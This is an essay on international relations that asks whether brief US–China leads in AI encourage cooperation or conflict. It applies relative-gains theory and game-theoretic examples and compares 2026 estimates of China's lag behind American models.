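# Whether short-lived AI leads dampen or intensify competition between states

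## Relative gains and what it means to lead in AI

Two states may fail to make a deal that would benefit both because one would gain more and might later turn the difference into power over the other. Scholars of international relations call this the relative-gains problem, and debated it mostly in the 1980s and 1990s with trade and military alliances in mind. The problem also arises with AI, but there the leading state may be only months ahead, and people disagree about whether such a short lead makes rivals more willing to deal with each other or more dangerous to each other.

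Suppose two rival states both build advanced AI systems, and one is seven months ahead. A third country proposes that each tell the other what dangerous behaviour it has found in its own systems and how it caught it. Both would have fewer accidents. But the leader has seen more of these problems, so the follower would learn more from the exchange, and some of what it learned would help it build stronger systems as well as safer ones. The leader could reason that it would lose little by signing, since the follower will work all this out within seven months anyway. It could also reason that seven months is its whole advantage, so it shouldn't give any of it away.

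In May 2026 the heads of state of China and the United States agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), a report from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Commentators disagree about how far such cooperation should go. Babic and Wong (2026) focus mostly on what each country gains, comparing the two to hunters who can each catch a rabbit alone but can bring down a stag only together. They count among the benefits of cooperation avoiding mistakes, such as an escalation that starts because one side overestimates the threat from the other. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from AI's potential to amplify a state's power and worry about which country ends up stronger.

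### Why realists expect states to refuse good deals

A state's absolute gain from a deal is what it gets, whatever its rival gets. Its relative gain is how much more or less it gets than its rival. Realists, who explain world politics by the struggle for security and power, hold that states cannot safely consider absolute gains alone because they exist under anarchy. Realists use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above states, rather than disorder. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that insecure states under anarchy must ask how a gain will be divided as well as whether there is one.

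Joseph Grieco (1988) sharpened the point in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, arguing that liberal institutionalists had misread what anarchy does to states. They accept that the world is anarchic but think treaties and organisations can make cooperation work. For them, the main danger in a deal is cheating, which good monitoring reduces. Grieco replied that anarchy leaves states without protection from attack as well as without anyone to enforce promises. A partner can keep every promise, come out of the deal stronger, and then use its strength, and monitoring does not help with that. In a passage quoted in Lieshout's *Neo-institutional realism* (1992), Grieco writes that a state will decline, leave or sharply limit an arrangement if it believes its partners are gaining more, even if this means giving up large absolute gains.

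Grieco tested the idea on the trade codes from the Tokyo Round of negotiations in the 1970s. According to Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes on his book, the European Community cooperated well with the United States where it was content with its share. It stalled on government procurement and technical standards, where it gained a good deal but thought the Americans would gain more. This is striking because the two were allies. The evidence is murky, though, because the Community expected to lose outright on subsidies, and a state that cared only about its own gains would have resisted there too.

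### Grieco's formula

Grieco wrote the realist view of a deal's value as:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is the rival's gain, and U is what the deal is worth to the state once it accounts for the gap between the two gains. The coefficient k is the state's sensitivity to relative gains, or how much weight it puts on a gap in the rival's favour. A state with k = 0 cares only about absolute gains.

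Suppose the safety deal would give the leader 3 and the follower 5, and both get 0 without it. The deal's value to the leader is U = 3 − 2k, where k is the weight it puts on the gap between the two gains, which rises with its suspicion of the follower. The leader signs if k is below 1.5 and refuses if k is above it. For example, the deal is worth 1 to the leader at k = 1 and −1 at k = 2. The follower's value is 5 + 2k, which is positive at any k, so only the leader might refuse. If the follower's gain were 9, the leader would refuse at any k above 0.5. If the follower's gain were still 5 but it gave the leader something worth 1, both would gain 4 and the leader would sign however suspicious it was.

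One of two faults Lieshout found in this is that Grieco's formula is less strict than his verbal rule. In Lieshout's example, a state expects 25 from a deal and its partner expects 60. Under the verbal rule the state would refuse, because its partner gains more, but with k at 0.7 the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is above zero, so the state accepts.

His other objection, which matters more for AI, is that Grieco's test leaves out the payoff without a deal, and that payoff is often not zero. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will accept an ally that gains far more from the alliance than the state itself does. Suppose, in the safety case, that without the deal each side would probably lose 2 from an accident. The leader then compares 3 − 2k with −2 and refuses only if k exceeds 2.5. Two officials who distrust the rival equally could disagree about signing just because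 they disagree about how likely accidents are.

The formula also shows a weakness in the stag hunt. Suppose half the stag is worth 4, a rabbit 3, and being abandoned 0. With k = 0, a hunter who trusts the other to stay does best by staying, since 4 is more than 3. But a hunter who leaves to catch a rabbit also leaves the other with nothing, and a relative-gains seeker values that gap. The rabbit is then worth 3 + 3k, which is more than 4 when k exceeds one third. The hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each hunter does better by deserting whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither deserted. If the rabbit is worth 1, this happens only when k exceeds 3. So Babic and Wong's picture holds between rivals only where the joint prize is much larger than what each could get alone, or where k is low.

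Snidal concluded in 1991 that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but matter much less if the underlying situation is not already a prisoner's dilemma, and less again with more than two competitors. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument rather than confront it. Snidal answered with a further proof in their exchange with Robert Powell, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993). The finding about more than two competitors offers limited comfort for AI, because two countries dominate the field and Snidal agrees with the realists that relative gains are a real problem between two states.

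### What raises and lowers k

Grieco thought k varied. In his view, it is lower between long-term allies who face a common enemy, though it never falls to zero, and higher when a state is in relative decline or can easily convert gains into military capabilities. Keohane and Martin (1995), who take the institutionalist side in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, add the number of major powers and whether military technology favours attack or defence. They also argue that institutions can help with unequal gains as well as with cheating, for instance by giving each side reliable information about what the other is getting.

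Conversion is the factor to watch, and American policy already assumes that it is high for AI. *The Myth of the AI Race* (Kahl 2026) describes a US government plan based on the premise that the country that dominates AI would gain overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages. Kahl thinks this premise is misleading, but k depends on what governments believe about conversion, whether or not they are right.

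How much a lead in AI matters depends on how long it lasts compared with the time needed to convert it into other advantages. If an army needs two years to turn a better model into better weapons, and its rival has an equally good model after seven months, the lead ends before it has produced any weapons. If the conversion takes a week, seven months is ample. A state can also keep an advantage after its lead ends, if it used the lead to seize a position the rival cannot take back. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) studies disputes of this general kind, in which whatever a state wins now improves its bargaining position later.

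This suggests treating k, or how much a state cares about relative gains, as a result of the state's circumstances and not as a fixed national trait. Powell built a model on that idea in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), and in *Anarchy in international relations theory* (1994) he suggested that Grieco's formula could at best be shorthand for a longer strategic calculation. Miller argues in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* that the old debate mistook effects for causes, and that k is what needs explaining. On this view, whether short AI leads dampen competition depends largely on whether they lower or raise k.

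*Motivations for choice* found that the weight people put on relative gains varies with their own beliefs, not only with the opponent and the situation. Maeda's *The America First Conception of National Interest* lists the pursuit of relative gains and a shortened time horizon among the defining features of the Trump administration's foreign policy. A government that looks only a year or two ahead will consider seven months a long time.

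### Lag and capability gap

"Leading in AI" can mean several things. According to *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026), in Washington it means computing scale, dominance and market value. Kahl argues that the United States and China are on different paths to leadership. The relative-gains problem concerns a narrower kind of lead, in which one state's systems can do things its rival's can't do yet.

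An AI lead can be measured in time or in capability. The lag is how long the follower takes to match what the leader could already do, and the capability gap is how much better the leader's systems are at a given moment. These are different measurements, though people often treat them as the same. A follower with a seven-month lag is where the leader was seven months ago, so the capability gap is the progress the leader has made since then, which can be small or large.

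As an illustration, suppose capability is measured by the length of the longest task a system can reliably finish, and this length doubles at a steady rate. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is then 2 raised to the power of the follower's lag divided by the doubling time.

| Lag | Doubling time | Leader's tasks compared with follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months | 1.4 times as long |
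| 7 months | 7 months | 2 times as long |
| 7 months | 3.5 months | 4 times as long |
| 5 months | 2.5 months | 4 times as long |

A shrinking lag in time does not prove that the leader's advantage in capability is shrinking. If a follower cuts its lag from seven months to five while the time capability takes to double falls from seven months to two and a half, the gap grows from one doubling to two.

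The size of a lead on a test does not translate directly into power. If breaking into a well-defended network takes a score of 80, a leader at 81 could do it and a follower at 79 could not, even though their scores are nearly equal.

### Two kinds of short-lived lead

The phrase "short-lived lead" covers two quite different situations.

One kind of short-lived lead changes hands between states. For example, State A has the best systems in January, State B passes it in August, and A is back in front the following spring. Neither state can count on staying ahead, and the gap between them may favour the other within a year.

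In the other, which is a standing lead with a short lag, the same state stays in front while the rival quickly matches each advance. State A introduces a new system in January and B equals it in August, but by then A has something better, which B equals the following March. After five years, A has been ahead every day, though it has never kept any one ability to itself for more than seven months.

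Relative gains depend heavily on whether the lead changes hands. Suppose being ahead for a year is worth 2 more to the leading state than to its rival. If the lead alternates yearly, the two states are level after four years. If one state leads throughout, it is 8 ahead. The claim that a lead "expires in seven months" is therefore true of the lead itself only if the lead changes hands. When one state stays ahead, its monopoly on each particular advance expires but its lead continues.

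Whether a state should worry about a monopoly on one advance or a standing lead depends on what gives the leader its power. A secret list of flaws in a rival's software loses its value once the rival's systems find the same flaws, so the monopoly matters in that case. If the advantage comes from having the better system whenever a crisis occurs, a standing lead provides it for as long as the lead lasts, however short the lag. A single measurement of the lag cannot show whether a lead will last, because a rival seven months behind today may be about to overtake or may still be seven months behind in 2030.

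### Attacks, and the two theses

A state may fear more from a rival's progress than an unequal deal, and it may go beyond refusing to sign and attack the rival. A preventive attack uses force or sabotage to try to stop a future shift in power. For example, a state might wreck a rival's data centre because it expects to be hopelessly outmatched in two years, even if the rival has no plans to harm it. A preemptive attack is one that a state makes because it believes the other side is about to strike. Wrecking the same data centre would be preemptive if the state believed a cyberattack was coming from there that night.

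The optimistic thesis is that a lead of a few months runs out before a state can turn it into lasting power, so rivals have less reason to fear unequal gains and more room to cooperate. The pessimistic thesis is that a brief lead makes states hurry, tempts them to strike or sabotage each other while they can, or becomes permanent if automated AI research lets it grow.

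## The argument that short leads weaken the realist objection

Realists would expect the leader in the safety exchange to hesitate even though it gains by signing. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) includes this among the risks of joint work on AI safety: a state that leads may refuse because its rival could use the cooperation to catch up. Optimists can accept everything realists believe about anarchy and still think the worry is misplaced when the lead is short. Their argument runs as follows:

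1. A gap in gains matters to a state only if its rival can turn the gap against it.
2. Turning a gap against a rival takes time, because conversion into military, economic or political power takes time.
3. A lead in AI ends before the leader has finished converting it.
4. So a lead of a few months gives neither state much reason to refuse a deal over relative gains.

The argument is meant to apply to both sides. The leader loses little by sharing, since it couldn't have used its advantage in time. The follower can accept a deal that leaves it behind, since the leader can't do much to it before it catches up. Either might still refuse for reasons unrelated to relative gains, such as the fear of exposing secrets about other sensitive technology.

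A short lag means the leader loses less by sharing, but it also makes the exchange less valuable to the follower. If the follower would discover the same dangerous behaviour by itself within seven months, the exchange gives it only seven months of fewer accidents.

### Why a gap matters only if a rival can use it

The best support for premise 1 is the model in Powell's 1991 article. Realists and liberals had explained conflict and cooperation by giving states different preferences. Powell instead assumed that all states wanted absolute gains, and varied their situation. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* compares this with how economists treat firms. Economists assume that a monopolist and a firm with many competitors both maximise profit, even though they behave differently.

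In Powell's model, two states interact over two periods. In the first, each chooses whether to cooperate, for instance by keeping its markets open, or to take advantage of the other, and these choices determine what each gains. Either state can then attack. The state that gained more has better odds of winning because it can spend more on its army, but fighting is costly. If neither attacks, they have a second period of economic dealings.

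In a simplified version with invented numbers, each state gets 3 in a period when both cooperate and 2 when both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If they shut each other out entirely, both get 0. Neither cooperates in the second and final period, because cheating then can't be punished later, so each gets 2. But they can agree beforehand to shut each other out in the second period if either cheats in the first. Where war is impossible, a state that keeps the deal gets 3 + 2 = 5 and a cheater gets 4 + 0 = 4, so both keep it.

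If the states can fight, the winner takes a prize worth 6, the loser gets nothing, and fighting reduces each state's payoff by c. States that gained equally have even odds, while a state that gained 3 more than its rival is certain to win. A cheater can now attack instead of accepting its punishment, and it ends up with 4 + 6 − c, which is more than 5 whenever c is below 5. If c is 3, the cheater gets 7, so neither state can trust the other and cooperation fails. If c is 8, attacking isn't worthwhile, so the threat of a shutout deters cheating and the two states cooperate just as they would if war were impossible.

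Both states in this example care about the gap only because it lets the state that is ahead win wars, and only when the losses from a war would be small enough to make winning worthwhile.

Powell does not discuss AI, and in his model the first-period gap still exists when the fighting starts. An AI lead of a few months might not last that long. If the victim has caught up by the time the cheater can attack, the odds are even again and the cheater's expected prize falls from 6 to 3. Cheating then yields 7 − c, which exceeds 5 only if c is below 2. More generally, if the cheater wins with probability p, cheating pays when c is below 6p − 1.

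| Cheater's lead when fighting starts | Chance of winning | Cooperation fails if fighting costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100% | 5 |
| Partly gone | 75% | 3.5 |
| Gone | 50% | 2 |

When the harm from fighting is between 2 and 5, a deal that would fail if leads lasted can succeed if they are short. Below 2, the deal fails either way, because a state facing punishment would rather gamble on an even fight. Well above 5, the length of the lead makes no difference, and all-out war between the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons, is surely in that range. If the model is a fair guide, short AI leads would do most to help cooperation where states fear less destructive kinds of conflict, such as sabotage or cyberattacks.

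Grieco called Powell's model constructive but objected, in a 1993 exchange with colleagues, that it left out other sources of sensitivity to relative gains. An obvious candidate is pressure short of war, such as a stronger state demanding better terms in the next trade negotiation. Premise 1 still holds if "turning the gap against" a rival includes this kind of pressure, but premise 2 becomes harder to defend, because a government can make a threat much faster than it can prepare for war.

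### Gains that accumulate and states that respond

John Matthews argued in *Current Gains and Future Outcomes* (1996) that states that will go on dealing with each other should worry about a gap in gains when gains accumulate, that is, when doing better in one round gives a state an advantage in the next. If each round starts afresh, a state can let its rival take the bigger share of one without being weaker in the next.

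The size of the gap between two states depends heavily on how much of it carries over from one round to the next. If one state gains 2 more than its rival in every round, and a fraction r of the existing gap remains when the next round begins, the total gap approaches 2/(1 − r). It stays at 2 if nothing carries over, and approaches 4 if half does and 20 if nine tenths does. If r is 1 or more, the gap grows without limit.

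Matthews's condition fits the optimistic argument well, although he wasn't writing about AI. A follower that keeps matching the leader's advances keeps closing the technical gap, but it doesn't undo everything the leader did in the meantime, such as signing up customers or spending the revenue on data centres. Technical leads could therefore expire every seven months while most of the economic gap carried over. The extreme case is a gain that stays with the winner and directly improves its odds in a later war, as territory does in Fearon's model.

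In *When Do "Relative Gains" Impede Trade?* (1997), James Morrow pointed out that the state with the smaller gain can respond to its rival's arming by arming too. For example, trade might bring one state 10 and its rival 14. If the rival spends half its gain on weapons, the first state can match that with 7 of its 10 and still be 3 better off than without trade. If the rival spends all 14, the first state can't match it from its gains alone. Morrow thought relative gains would seldom be a good reason for rivals not to trade.

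Morrow doesn't discuss AI either. Applied to AI, his argument makes a short lag reassuring because the follower can respond quickly, but the response has to come before the harm does. Responding also uses resources. In the trade example, the deal survives, but each state has bought 7 more in weapons. Short leads in AI could likewise make states more willing to sign agreements but also make them compete harder outside those agreements.

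### Two rivals or several

*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) finds that relative gains matter most between two states. With only two, one state's relative gain is the other's loss, so two states that cared only about relative gains would have nothing to agree on. If there is a third, a state that refuses a deal with one of the others also gives up a chance to pull ahead of the state left out.

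In the safety exchange, the leader gains 3 and the follower gains 5. If a third power stays out and gains nothing, the leader loses 2 relative to the follower but gains 3 relative to the third power. Its two rivals gain 2.5 on average, less than the leader's 3, so a leader that worries about both equally will sign however much weight it puts on relative gains. The two-state problem remains if the leader worries only about the follower.

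Snidal's article doesn't cover AI or how long a lead lasts. A shorter lag between the United States and China wouldn't by itself change the number of rivals, but if published research and copied methods keep China close behind, they may also bring other countries within reach of the frontier. If only two countries can afford the computing power, however, there will be only two competitors no matter how short the lag is.

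Peter Liberman also argued, in *Trading with the Enemy* (1996), that relative gains are less dangerous when there are several great powers. If alliances are fluid, he wrote, a state is unlikely to make itself safer by trading less with a rival. He studied Britain's trade with Germany before the First World War and American trade with Japan before the Second, and concluded that relative economic gains had not mattered very much. Both pairs of countries then went to war with each other. The cases are decent evidence that governments will trade with a dangerous rival, but much weaker evidence that doing so is wise.

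Liberman does not discuss AI, and his argument about fluid alliances is hard to apply to a contest between two countries. Two of his other points apply more easily. He warned that economic conflict can itself make a rival more threatening, so a leading state that refuses to cooperate in order to protect a seven-month advantage might still face a more threatening rival long after the advantage has gone. He also complained that earlier studies had mixed up policies meant to make a state secure with policies meant to make it rich. The same confusion is possible with AI. If a government withholds technology to protect its companies' profits, showing that the lead is too short to be a military danger won't persuade it to stop.

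### Who makes the argument about AI

Most of the people who now make versions of this argument are law professors, and several are more concerned with domestic regulation than with treaties. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that dropping safety rules doesn't give a country a durable lead, because AI capabilities spread so quickly that performance gaps close within months. The country would be giving up lasting safety for temporary speed. By the same reasoning, if a temporary lead isn't worth losing a good safety law, it may not be worth losing a good treaty either.

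Arbel and Tokson (2026) come closer to the full argument in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, published in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security. They argue that military competition in AI has no finish line and that a temporary lead brings only minimal rewards. In their view, a state could secure a lasting win only by using its advantage to disable its rival permanently, whether by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research and keeping watch afterwards, or threatening it with annihilation.

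Proponents of this argument also think that racing ahead partly shortens the leader's own lead, because it helps the follower. When OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, it disclosed little about how the model worked. Competitors could still see from the release that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version four months later.

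Arbel and Tokson concede that countries have held leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technology that prints the finest patterns on computer chips. They think AI is different because it spreads through papers, hired researchers and access to the models themselves, whereas those leads rest on factories, capital and manufacturing know-how. But AI runs on chips, so the lithography lead is hard to separate from AI. They also concede that self-improving AI might produce a durable lead, though they doubt that the gains would be large enough.

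Their answer on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is weaker. They grant that its strategic advantages could be enormous, but reply that building it before anyone knows how to make it safe would be reckless. That is a good reason not to race, but it doesn't show that a state that built it first would soon lose its lead.

In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, also in Lawfare, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They compare the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets a bullet in the head. A runner with a head start of nine and a half miles should run, but two runners who start level should call off the race.

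If winning is worth 10, losing −30 and a truce 0, racing has a higher expected value than a truce only for a state with more than a 75 percent chance of winning. At a 95 percent chance, the expected value of racing is 8, and at 50 percent it is −10.

This case for a truce between evenly matched rivals doesn't depend on premise 3. It is stronger if the winner would stay ahead forever, because the fear of permanent defeat is what makes the truce attractive. Arbel and Tokson want states to relax because winning brings so little. A government can't easily believe that and also accept Goldstein and Salib's reason for stopping the same race, which is that losing could be terrible.

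Goldstein and Salib concede that some races have "momentum", meaning that each further step ahead is worth more than the one before. They think the AI race would have momentum if AI began to speed up its own development, and that a state already in front would then have reason to race harder. Their advice therefore applies to states that are level, and a government that has stayed several months ahead for years may not think it is level. They also warn that the mere prospect of one side leaping ahead could prompt the other to start a war while it still has a chance.

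A second essay, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), considers the extreme case of premise 3. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so a leader could let its rival catch up at once by sharing every new model, and neither would get a decisive military advantage from having the best AI. But each would suspect the other of secretly building something better and sharing an inferior version. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose a jointly run laboratory good enough that neither side could expect to beat it alone.

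They add that the two countries would need roughly equal computing power to run the models. A state with the same model but 10,000 times less computing power could run 10,000 times fewer copies. This is a serious problem for the simple version of premise 3, because a follower can match the leader's best model within months and still get far less work done with it.

### A short lead that might not be short

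The strongest logical objection to the optimistic argument is that a short lead removes the fear only if everyone is sure it is short. Even if AI leads do expire in months, a state has to decide on a deal before it knows that the current lead will.

A small doubt about whether leads expire can make the leader refuse the safety exchange. The leader values the deal at 3 − 2k, where k is the weight it puts on relative gains, so it signs when k is below 1.5. Suppose it is almost certain that leads expire, in which case k is 0.5, but sees a small chance that whichever state is ahead at some later date will stay ahead for good. Helping the follower could be disastrous in that second case, so k would be 30. Because the formula is linear, the leader can use the average k. If the chance of the second case is 3 percent, the average is about 1.4 and the leader signs, but at 4 percent the average is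 about 1.7 and it refuses.

Realists disagree about how states handle this kind of risk. Some think governments prepare for the worst case, so any doubt might be enough to prevent the deal. Others think governments consider how likely the danger is and will accept some risk for a large economic gain. The second view leaves much more room for the optimistic argument, but as the example shows, even a government that calculates probabilities can refuse the deal because of a small chance of danger.

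Both sides also have to be sure that the lead will be short. Washington might be certain that its lead will last only seven months, but believe that Beijing fears it will be permanent. Washington then has to prepare for what Beijing might do out of fear, and Beijing may take those preparations as a sign that it was right to be afraid. Arbel and Tokson themselves describe this kind of spiral, suggesting that talk of an AI race may be a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it.

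There is also evidence that officials are not sure leads are short. The American AI Action Plan of 2025 makes global dominance its main goal and promises economic and military benefits to whoever has the largest AI ecosystem. Some of this may be rhetoric, but a rival can't tell how much. It also can't rely on public models to measure the lead if it suspects the leader of holding back better ones.

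Powell argued in *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004) that large and rapid shifts in relative power can cause bargaining to fail even when both sides know all the relevant facts, so certainty might not be enough even if states could get it.

### What premises 2 and 3 need

Premise 2 depends more on the quickest harmful use of a lead than on the typical one. A rival will worry more about a way into its power grid that takes a week to find than about an army that takes years to improve. The premise also requires that the leader gain nothing during its months in front that it can keep after losing the lead.

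When conversion takes years, the follower usually has to go through it too, so the leader's advantage is delayed but not removed. If the leader has a new model in January 2027 and needs two years to build a weapon with it, the weapon is ready in January 2029. A follower that is seven months behind has an equally good model in August 2027, but if it also needs two years, its weapon isn't ready until August 2029. The leader loses its monopoly on the model in August 2027 but still has a seven-month monopoly on the weapon in 2029.

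Slow conversion does give the follower time to prepare. In this example, it has the model for 17 months before the leader's weapon arrives. Premise 3 can still support the conclusion if the follower can use that time to build a defence, if it can convert the model faster than the leader did, or if seven months is too short for the leader to achieve anything with a better weapon. Otherwise, matching the leader's model on time won't protect the follower.

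The lag may also be the wrong measure of how long a lead lasts. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, distinguishes it from catch-up time, the time the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped advancing. In Gan's model, the follower does its own research and also copies what the leader has learned. Copying closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. On its own, it would halve the gap in about six and a half months but never quite close it, because there is less left to copy as the gap narrows.

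In Gan's illustrative scenario, a follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. If that follower had as much computing power as the leader, Gan calculates that it would need only 4.4 months. Suppose a leader stopped advancing to concentrate on exploiting its lead, and needed eight months to do so. Premise 3 would then be true against the follower with equal computing power but false against the other, even though both started six months behind.

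## How long AI leads last

The optimistic argument depends on AI leads ending within months. The two newest estimates of the American lead over China look hard to reconcile. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put China's top models around 3 percent behind their American rivals in October 2026, the smallest gap on record. Seven weeks later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on training models on the outputs of American ones.

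The 3 percent and nine-month figures could both be right. The first is a capability gap on some set of tests and the second is a lag in time, and a small difference in scores can take a long time to close.

Most 2026 estimates put China four to nine months behind the United States in AI. A Mozilla report put Chinese open models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, estimated the American lead at six to nine months, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April that the lag was "several months or more".

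### From test scores to months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes both its measurement of the lag and its method. It combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses many because no single benchmark stays useful for long before models get nearly everything right.

The statistics come from exam marking, as scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains. Each benchmark has a difficulty D, which is the capability a model needs to score 50 percent, and a slope a, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model with capability C should then score about

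score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so that the predicted scores come as close as possible to the real ones.

A hypothetical example shows why this is better than comparing raw scores. If two models have capabilities of 160 and 170, and benchmarks have a slope of 0.2, the models score 88 and 98 percent on a benchmark of difficulty 150, a gap of 10 points. On a benchmark of difficulty 170, the same models score 12 and 50 percent, a gap of 38 points. Any two models will seem to converge on a test that both have nearly mastered.

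Epoch measures China's lag on a given day by how long ago the best American model was last no better than the best Chinese model now available, counting scores within one point as equal. In mid-December 2025, for example, the best Chinese models scored about 145. None had matched OpenAI's o3, which came out in April and scored about 147, so China was roughly eight months behind.

Epoch found that Chinese models have lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. The longest was for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. Every model at the frontier during this period was American.

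Small revisions to the scores can change these figures. In a later version of its table, Epoch AI lists DeepSeek's V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, at 146.5 and o3 at 147.3. V3.2 now counts as level with o3 under the one-point rule, so a revision of less than two points would make the lag for that month noticeably shorter.

Epoch more recently estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. This is a reasonable stand-in for the gap between China and the United States, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed.

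Epoch's 2026 estimate of a four-month lag is based on a generous test, so it does not show that China has cut its lag from seven months. Epoch recalculated the index many times on randomly resampled scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of the reruns. If Epoch had required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would have been six months, close to the earlier seven. The average capability gap was 8 points, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released more than eight months apart.

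### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of an AI lead can differ by half a year depending on the tests used. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. In DeepSeek's own reported results, V4 was about as good as American models that were only two months old.

DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, and developers can train for public ones. CAISI included tests that the public can't see. On a public mathematics contest, DeepSeek's V4 scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On CAISI's private programming benchmark, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI is part of the US government, one of the two rivals, so its results call for some caution. But it committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, which makes a flattering result harder to arrange.

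A lead of only months can also mean a large difference in capability on CAISI's scale. GPT-5.5, released at about the same time as V4, rated 460 points higher, which corresponds to more than ten times the odds of solving a given task.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index instead found American and Chinese models nearly equal on a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and led the best Chinese model by 2.7 percent, or about 40 points. On the chess-style scale that such leaderboards normally use, a 40-point lead means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time.

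The gap on this leaderboard is small, but it measures something different from capability at the frontier, because many of the questions people ask are easy enough for both models to answer well. The percentage means very little because the rating scale has no true zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6 percent without changing any model. The gap was also smaller a year earlier, when DeepSeek's R1 trailed by 0.4 percent.

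A single release can change these figures a lot. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of the performance gap fell from 9 percent in May 2026 to 6 percent in June, after one strong release by the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

The argument peaked on 16 July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the next day that America's commanding lead was gone. On Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks, K3 beat the week-old GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's five-week-old Fable 5 on 12.

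scaling01, a pseudonymous analyst, objected that Moonshot's list was heavy on vision and on tasks where models act as agents, and had little serious mathematics and no safety-relevant tests. The British and American government evaluators soon added a narrower piece of evidence. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they found K3 well below the latest American models at hacking, though that is only one domain.

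scaling01 also pointed out that "months behind" can look back or forward. Epoch and CAISI look back, to when the leader was where the follower is now. Looking forward to when the follower will reach where the leader is today gives something close to Gan's catch-up time. The two figures are the same only if both sides improve at the same rate. By scaling01's estimates, Anthropic was gaining 25 ECI points a year and Moonshot about 14. If Moonshot were 7 points behind, Anthropic would have been at Moonshot's level a little over three months ago, but Moonshot would need six months to reach Anthropic's.

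scaling01's estimates for July 2026 show how much these choices matter:

| Measure | China's lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's index, a weighted average of mostly practical tasks, looking back | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| ECI, looking back | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| ECI, looking forward to China matching Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | about 11 months |

The forward-looking figure is the relevant one for relative gains, because a leader wants to know how long it will be the only one with a new ability. It is also the least reliable, because it assumes that past trends continue. When scaling01 used the trends of the two fastest Chinese companies instead of the national trend, the estimate was a little under nine months.

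### A short lag and a long lead

By Epoch's measure, the United States stayed ahead of China from 2023 until at least the end of 2025, although China matched each American advance fairly soon. scaling01's estimates extend that lead to July 2026, for a total of about three and a half years.

This seriously weakens the optimistic argument, which now holds only where an advantage depends on being the only state with a particular ability. There is no sign that the advantage of having the better system whenever a crisis happens is ending.

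Some advances also take longer than average to match. Suppose a state needs ten months to turn a new model into something that would hurt its rival. The rival would catch up in time if the lag were the typical seven months, but would be four months too late if it were 14, as it was for GPT-4. Nobody knows on the day of a release how long the lag will be, and a cautious government will plan for the longer one.

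Epoch's and CAISI's results are better evidence about the power of American and Chinese models than the preference leaderboard is, because they take the difficulty of the tasks into account. The two organisations used different benchmarks, and both found a lag of well over a month or two. On the leaderboard, American and Chinese models have traded the top places since 2025, according to Caixin Global. A government that trusted the leaderboard could believe that the two countries were level, which is the situation in which Goldstein and Salib advise calling off the race.

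### Why followers catch up without overtaking

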